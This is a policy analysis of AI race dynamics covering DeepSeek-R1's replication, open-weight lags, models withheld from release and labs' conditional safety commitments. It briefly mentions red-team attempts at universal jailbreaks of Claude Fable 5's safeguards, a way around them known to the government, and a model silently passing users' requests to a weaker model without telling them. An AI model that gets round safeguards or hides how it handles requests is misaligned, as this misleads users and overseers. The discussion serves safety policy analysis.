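DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, and it left out many of the training settings until a peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the attempts to fill these gaps. Many teams took a shortcut: they had R1 solve mathematics and coding problems, kept the correct solutions and trained a smaller model to imitate its chains of thought.

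DeepSeek had done the same with 800,000 examples and released the resulting small models. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME. Two outside teams soon matched it with models of the same size, scoring 72.7 and 73.0 per cent, though they did not match R1 itself. A third team's model, LIMO, reached 57.1 per cent with only 817 examples, taken from human experts and several models including R1.

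Others tried to reproduce the reinforcement learning. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes several of these projects, including Open-R1, a plan by the AI company Hugging Face to rebuild the whole process in public, and TinyZero, a low-cost version from the University of California, Berkeley. The results were less reliable than those from imitation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested models that outside teams made by applying more reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest model. Only one, DeepScaleR, was clearly better across the tests. Another team's reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent were not statistically significant in the retest.

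This fits the argument AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made in *Clopen AI* (2016) that papers are less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reproduce a result from a written description alone. In R1's case, the finished model was more useful than the paper for building other reasoning models.

R1 set off crisis meetings at competitors and a crash in Nvidia's share price, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, 11 days after R1, but had already announced the larger o3 in December, so R1 did not prompt OpenAI to develop these models.

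R1's success had a clearer influence on companies' willingness to release weights. The head of the Chinese company Baidu had argued for closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attributes the change to competition from successful open models. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. (It had released GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse.)

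### How capability spreads

R1 and its copies illustrate most of the ways in which one developer can learn from another.

| Channel | Example | Can a lab close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | DeepSeek's account of its training method | Yes |
| Open weights | R1 and DeepSeek's smaller models | Only before release |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Small models that imitate R1's reasoning | Partly |
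| Staff moves | Researchers who take their knowledge to a new employer | Partly |
| Knowing that something works | o1's published scores | Only by hiding the product too |

A lab can stop publishing papers, but this makes it harder to hire. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. A lab can easily withhold a model's weights, but it can't recall them once they are released, since removing the model from a website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

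Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, is harder to prevent because every customer receives outputs. Media reports in January 2025 said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of doing this. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its underlying model had learned from web pages containing many answers those models had written. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told *Scientific American* that he could not completely rule out such copying, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without it. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, which may have kept DeepSeek from imitating them, but DeepSeek still caught up.

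Bostrom also called the movement of staff and interns an important way for ideas to spread. A lab can stop departing researchers from taking code, but they will still remember which experiments failed. California, where many of the labs are based, voids most noncompete agreements.

The fact that a method works is the hardest thing about it to keep secret. Before o1, a lab considering a large investment in reinforcement learning could not be sure it would work. OpenAI's announcement showed that it did, and that more reinforcement learning brought further gains. OpenAI could hardly have hidden this while selling the model, since its rivals could use o1 as easily as its customers.

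It is unclear how much DeepSeek owed to this announcement. Its researchers had introduced GRPO in early 2024, before o1, so they may already have been heading in the same direction. Alibaba also released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in late 2024. The two companies could have reached the technique within months of o1 because OpenAI had shown them what to try, or because the field was already close to finding it.

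### Losing the option to pause

Bostrom had described the danger of such rapid spread eight years earlier. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay close to the leader.

He imagines an AI system that works but needs six more months of work to make it safe. A lab with a lead of less than six months would have to let a less careful developer overtake it to finish this work, and might lose its influence over what happened next. Precautions that weaken a system create the same problem. If a safe AI ran a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, only a lab with a large lead could use it without falling behind. A crowded field is also more likely to include a developer that goes ahead without safeguards.

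This argument applies more strongly to some kinds of publication than to others. Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods is "unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. He also favours openness about a lab's goals and governance, since rivals who trust one another have less reason to hurry. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Openness about science and code has mostly good effects in the short term but is dangerous near the end of the race, when a leader may need time to add safeguards.

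Whatever labs publish long before the decisive stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so a lab could publish freely at first and stop later. But as Bostrom notes, a lab that reserves the right to stop publishing cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

Reasoning models also show that safety methods and capabilities can be hard to separate. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, which prevented rivals from training on them but also prevented outside researchers from searching them for signs of deception.

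### The case for publishing

When OpenAI was founded as an open project in 2015, Musk said that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible" with it. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits. He adds that developers who expect to share in those benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety.

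In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is a reduction in enmity, and the model helps to show where the two sides disagree. In the earlier example, the leader had a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, which gave a safety level of 0.4 (the lead divided by enmity). If openness halves the lead and leaves enmity unchanged, safety falls to 0.2. If it halves both, safety stays at 0.4. Openness therefore makes the race safer only when it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Openness might also reduce the incentive to invest in new ideas, since rivals could use them for free. Gan's 2026 model implies that perfect openness would slow labs down.

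So far there is more evidence that leads are shrinking than that the prize is. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, closed providers took 96 per cent of revenue from models between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). This was after R1 had supposedly upset the industry, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used R1 for economically valuable work.

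That may be changing. Cloutier and colleagues think that two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights. But open-weight models are much cheaper, so their share of revenue may be far smaller than their share of use.

Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Tunstall said that unless companies share much of their process, it is very hard to evaluate whether their systems pose risks. Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the paper's reviewers, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which allowed others to verify and improve its algorithms. Bostrom thinks outside scrutiny may help safety more than capability, because a lab will soon find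 out if it has overrated its system's abilities but may not find out if it has overrated the system's safety.

The usual objection to open publication is misuse, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek acknowledged this risk in its paper. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

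*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they have shown that its risks are manageable. This would help against misuse but do less about racing, because a lab's rivals might still learn how to catch up from a model that nobody could misuse.

### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long the leading labs can keep an advantage. It has also become politically important. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese labs.

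Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The engineer Sebastian Raschka counts the days between the release of an open model and the release of the first closed model with the same score, according to Head Topics (2026).

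| Who measured | What they compared | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months | October 2025 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| UK AISI | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months | August 2026 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
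| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release | 64 days | December 2026 |

Part of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate.

Raschka's figure is low partly because he measures the lag on the day an open model is released, when it is smallest. On December 3, 93 days had passed since a closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Some of those who measure the lag also have an interest in the result. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

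All these comparisons use publicly available models, so they may understate the closed labs' lead. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 about four months before releasing it.

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. When Kimi K3 topped a popular ranking of coding models in 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that America could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Few people can run such a model themselves, but a rival lab easily could. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips.

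A lab deciding whether to pause may have more to fear from closed rivals than from open models. In Epoch AI's data from the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 158, Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Claude Opus 4.7 156, differences smaller than the margins of error. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored about 152. If OpenAI had paused then, the rivals closest to overtaking it would have been Google and Anthropic, neither of which was publishing its best models' weights. Less openness could have kept Chinese developers further behind without giving any of these three labs more time before another overtook it.

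### What labs still publish

Bostrom wrote in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the move away from this openness to GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. From then on, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights and training procedures secret.

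Meta was the main American exception for several years, with its Llama models. But it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only as an online service. Alibaba also keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed. Openness wins developers users and attention, so they may find it more attractive while they are trying to catch up than once they have a lead to protect.

Even releases described as open are now only partly open. Mozilla counted 16 notable ones, and none included the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which sets the standard definition of open-source software.

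The evidence shows that closed labs withhold the methods behind their best models, but they still publish safety reports and alignment research. This division is close to the one Bostrom recommended, although commercial interest would lead to much the same result. The evidence does not show that labs have stopped publishing research in general, which would require a count of papers to establish.

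### Has secrecy slowed anyone?

OpenAI's secrecy about o1 did little to delay competitors. DeepSeek matched it with R1 130 days after o1's announcement, and would have needed some of that time for training and testing even with full instructions. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 165 days after o1's announcement. That was only five weeks after R1's release, so DeepSeek's paper probably made little difference to Anthropic's model.

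Secrecy may have had more effect on how many developers could follow. While o1 was the only model of its kind, companies with strong researchers and plenty of chips could work out something similar. After DeepSeek released R1, university groups and small companies could too, at least with small models. The computer scientist Huan Sun told Scientific American that almost all research on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around when R1 was released.

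The best evidence that secrecy now works better is from late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation and that DeepSeek is struggling with American labs' hidden chains of thought. It suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine months.

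However, the United States was also tightening Chinese companies' access to rented chips at the time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for that reason. Raschka's figures also include contrary evidence, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leading models when it was released, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. Separating the effect of secrecy from that of the chip rules would require a period in which only one of them changed.

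## Models held back from release

On three occasions, a leading lab kept a model from the public although no rival had promised to do the same. OpenAI withheld the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic withheld the first Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. How much this restraint achieves depends largely on what competitors do in the meantime.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write several coherent paragraphs in a row. In February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It published a paper and a version 8 per cent of the size, but withheld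 the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, presents this "staged release" as the approach from the beginning. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted it only in May, after deciding to withhold the full version.

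Several other developers were cautious. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, GROVER, and withheld its largest versions. OpenAI's six-month review noted that the AI company Hugging Face, which had made a chatbot from GPT-2, also decided against releasing a large model. But by August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete GPT-2. Some of these groups also chose a staged release.

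Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the full model to selected research institutions, which found that its writing could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. When OpenAI released the model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build such a model even if no one released one. It still thought staged release was likely to be a foundation of responsible publication.

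The lack of misuse could mean that OpenAI exaggerated the danger or that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models improved.

The delay did OpenAI little harm, because GPT-2 was a research project rather than a product. The case is therefore better evidence of how researchers follow one another's example than of restraint under commercial pressure. A staged release also works only if the weights don't leak before the developer releases them. When Stability AI staged the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, someone leaked the weights 12 days after the company first offered access through a hosted service, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

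### The first Claude

Anthropic trained Claude in the spring of 2022, when the company was a start-up of roughly 50 people. Releasing the model could have made Anthropic famous, but according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company chose to use Claude for safety research instead.

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held the model back because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and did not want to start a race. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in February 2026, he said that a race might not leave enough time to build such systems safely.

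Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. "And then we waited, someone else did," Amodei recalled in the same interview, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He concluded that the race had begun and Anthropic could now release its model. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had started deploying Claude because the gap between it and the best public models was smaller. Worries about Claude's safety don't explain why the timing depended on other companies' models, so the fear of starting a race probably mattered more by then. Anthropic's behavior matched the *Conditionally Safe* strategy from the development-race experiment, since it started cautiously and then did what its rival had done.

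Amodei puts Anthropic's delay at roughly six months and thinks the world "probably" gained a few months from it. Anthropic had a finished model in the summer, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so the decision postponed the public race by three to six months at most.

When Anthropic held Claude back, it gave up the rewards of a launch to avoid causing a rush to release. Claude may have helped cause that rush anyway. OpenAI's executives reportedly hurried ChatGPT out because they feared a rival chatbot, which may have been Claude, though it is uncertain how much they knew about it.

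In *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, Perrigo estimates that the decision to hold back the model probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him the choice had not been totally clear-cut. He has also said that it had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture.

Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, treat Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, an action that shows the sender's intentions because the sender gives something up to take it. But a signal can reassure rivals only if they see it. Anthropic published its explanation more than three months after ChatGPT's release, too late to persuade OpenAI that it had no need to hurry. The explanation might still make Anthropic's later promises more believable.

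Most of this account comes from Amodei and his company. The reports agree with one another largely because they have the same source.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

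Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available. It gave access to 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The partners included Google, so at least one competitor had access to the model.

Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, on April 14, OpenAI offered vetted security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model with fewer restrictions on security work, and said it would extend its access programme to thousands of people. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the programme to February, so Anthropic's announcement can explain at most the timing of the expansion, although The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of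 defenders* called the move a direct response to Anthropic. OpenAI also said it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for more powerful future models.

By May 7, tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had both models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

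On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic also said that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

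Seven days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards it called robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from finding all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

The two June statements can be reconciled. The first called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safeguards are strong partly because they are imprecise. Separate AI systems screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They redirect most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic said it set them this way to release the model "both safely and quickly". It released the model sooner by making it less useful to some customers, without weakening the protection against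 misuse.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. None succeeded, though AISI made some progress in a short trial.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it switched both models off for everyone. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, could do everything the government had been shown. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported that the government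 lifted the order on June 30 and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How much time a lab gains

| Model | Similar model elsewhere | General release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Five replications within about six months | After nearly nine months |
| First Claude | ChatGPT, after three to six months | After roughly six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5, nearly as capable, within a month | After nine weeks, as Fable 5 |

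In each case, someone else had a similar model before the lab released the one it had held back. Anthropic has said that this is why it released the first Claude. OpenAI mentioned that others could replicate GPT-2, but gave more weight to the lack of misuse. Anthropic said it released Fable 5 because its safeguards had improved, although three days later it defended the release by pointing to GPT-5.5's abilities.

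The argument for this pattern is sensible. Withholding a model protects people only until a similar one is available with weaker safeguards. After that, a lab that keeps withholding its model still loses customers but prevents less harm. But if labs follow this reasoning, the least cautious lab able to build a similar model determines how long the others hold theirs back.

A short delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time well. The partners in Project Glasswing had about two months to repair specific flaws, and no later model from any developer can exploit the flaws they fixed. Holding back the first Claude gave Anthropic's researchers time with a capable model, but it is much harder to say what the public gained from those months. The wait for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview was probably longer. Based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyberattack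 skills, one would have arrived between August and November.

### Withholding is not slowing

Withholding a release does not slow development unless the lab also trains its next model later, or makes it less capable, than it otherwise would. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have done so in these cases. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 the year after GPT-2. While Mythos Preview was still unavailable to the public, Anthropic gave AISI a newer version, which did better in AISI's tests than the first and was the one that completed both simulations. Two months after the April announcement, Anthropic had a successor ready for sale.

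Around the time of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it would not pause unilaterally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

Withholding a model may even help a lab to pull ahead, because its own engineers can use the model every day while competitors can't train on its outputs. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories, according to company figures relayed by Fudan University. The figure does not separate out Mythos Preview's share, but a lab that relies this heavily on its models could use its best model to speed up development of the next without releasing it.

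Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, saying it was worried about accelerating AI development. The Center for AI Safety reports that critics suspected the company did not want to help its competitors. Both explanations fit the restriction. The restriction was initially invisible, so users would not know when Fable 5 had passed their request to a weaker model.

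A withheld model takes no customers from rival labs, so they face less commercial pressure to match it. But if they fear recursive self-improvement, the models a lab uses internally matter to them as much as those it sells, and they may respond to what they hear about a model even if they can't buy it.

A cautious lab that holds back a model must decide whether to disclose it. If it keeps quiet, as Anthropic did in 2022, it avoids telling competitors that the capability exists. But they can't see its restraint, and rumours may lead them to expect a launch. If it announces the model, as Anthropic did in 2026, rivals can see that it is holding back and may follow its example. But they also learn what is possible and how far behind they are, which may make the race seem more urgent.

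There are signs that announced restraint spreads. After GPT-2's staged release, some other groups staged their own. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a note on a TIME article, reports that by late April 2026 leading companies were increasingly restricting their most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had much the same arrangement, with a guarded model for the public and a less restricted one for vetted specialists. But OpenAI had started its version before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Anthropic's example cannot be the whole reason.

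### Publicity or a shortage of chips?

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also a good way to advertise it. In 2019, critics accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to generate hype, according to KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The digital rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up, but did not say whether the company should have released the model. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare, though his institute had also held back the large versions of the GROVER model.

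In April 2026, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos Preview, Axios reported. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince investors that they deserved enormous valuations. Altman had an obvious interest in making the accusation, and OpenAI was itself restricting access to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

A wish for publicity does not explain well why Anthropic held back the first Claude, since launching before ChatGPT would have brought the company far more attention than a quiet delay. There is good evidence that the danger from Mythos Preview was real. AISI's tests were independent of Anthropic, and developers had already patched the flaws that the company described in detail. The independent software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. None of this rules out a wish for publicity, since a company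 can benefit from a true warning.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Once Glasswing participants used up their free credits, it charged them $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Anthropic planned to remove even the cheaper Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed.

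But a company that is short of chips can raise prices or limit each customer's use. It doesn't need to choose customers by whether they maintain critical software. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a better test because they are the same underlying model at the same price. Anthropic offered the version with full safeguards to everyone and the version without cyber safeguards only to organizations it had approved. A chip shortage can't explain that difference, though it could help explain why Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale and waited for a cheaper successor.

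## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

When OpenAI and Anthropic held models back, they decided case by case. Labs have also published promises about how they will handle more dangerous future models. These promises have to allow for rivals who make none or break theirs, and how labs deal with this has changed a good deal since 2018.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI before it did. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the runner-up credibly made such a promise, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

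But the promise applies only if another project gets close "before we do", and OpenAI wrote in the same document that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". A lab level with its rivals, as OpenAI was in spring 2026, can always believe it will get close first. When several labs are equally close, there is also no single project to assist.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The clause's current status is less clear, but it still seems to stand. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out the ideas that guide the company's work in *Our principles* and did not include a promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That probably goes too far, because Altman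 neither mentioned the Charter nor withdrew it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, clause included, in late June. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, also appears to count the clause among the commitments that survived.

Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That sounds more like a joint pause than one lab leaving the race.

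### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for biological laboratories. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Each level required its own precautions, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

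Anthropic wrote in a footnote that just because other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it took this position to avoid a "race to the bottom", and made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Thirteen months later, in October 2024, Anthropic reversed that position in another footnote. It said that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge that total risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The May 2025 version kept both this footnote and the promise to pause training. The promise had therefore been conditional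 for 16 months before the revision that made headlines.

Other labs wrote similar exceptions. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to present its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and noted that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. DeepMind's exception is broader because it can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

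### The revision of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to stop training or deploying models whenever it lacked the required safeguards. It also stopped using fixed lists to define the precautions that more capable future models would need. It kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It can still choose to pause, which it made explicit in April after readers found the new wording unclear.

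In place of the commitment, Anthropic separated what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks every developer should do. It wrote of the latter recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For AI that can automate AI research, for example, it recommends that developers show that even a top-tier state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Its own plan is more modest and includes ambitious security research and detailed records of all critical development work.

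Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". One goal was to find ways around its own bioweapon safeguards more effectively than all the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. Goals like this may well speed up safety work, but missing one does not stop a training run.

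Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report explaining why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create, the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company.

Anthropic made three promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that seem likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

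| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
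| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when formal models predict the most danger. They also don't require a delay for an AI model that could help build bioweapons but not automate research. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. In July 2026, it decided that a steady pace of progress would not count as crossing the research threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

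### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because it feared that the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* identified him as Jared Kaplan.

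Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would apply even to a lab with no competitors. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to prove them dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. One company might also be unable to take some of the precautions Anthropic expected to need. For instance, the strongest of RAND's five security levels is "currently not possible" without help from governments.

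Uncertainty and technical difficulty led Anthropic to expect that its old policy would require a long pause. A lab without competitors could have waited, but Anthropic removed the requirement because of competition. It changed the policy in anticipation, acknowledging that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that many people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. He also reported that some outsiders now considered all labs' safety commitments worthless.

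In Anthropic's defence, it explained the change openly. It could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safety levels so weakly that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It had also given notice of a possible retreat in a 2024 footnote, though readers could easily miss it. The critics still have a point about trust, because rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite before it becomes hard to keep. Semafor reported that a board member had written that the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a phrase for binding yourself in advance because you expect to be tempted later.

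Anthropic still makes some unilateral promises. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. This delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause.

### How two careful labs can both relax

An exception for careless rivals looks harmless if one lab has it. It is more dangerous if they all do.

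Suppose two labs each have a model that could help someone build a bioweapon. The table shows the yearly chance of catastrophe. A second model without safeguards adds little to that chance, because an attacker needs only one.

| | Lab B keeps its safeguards | Lab B relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps its safeguards** | 1% | 10% |
| **Lab A relaxes them** | 10% | 12% |

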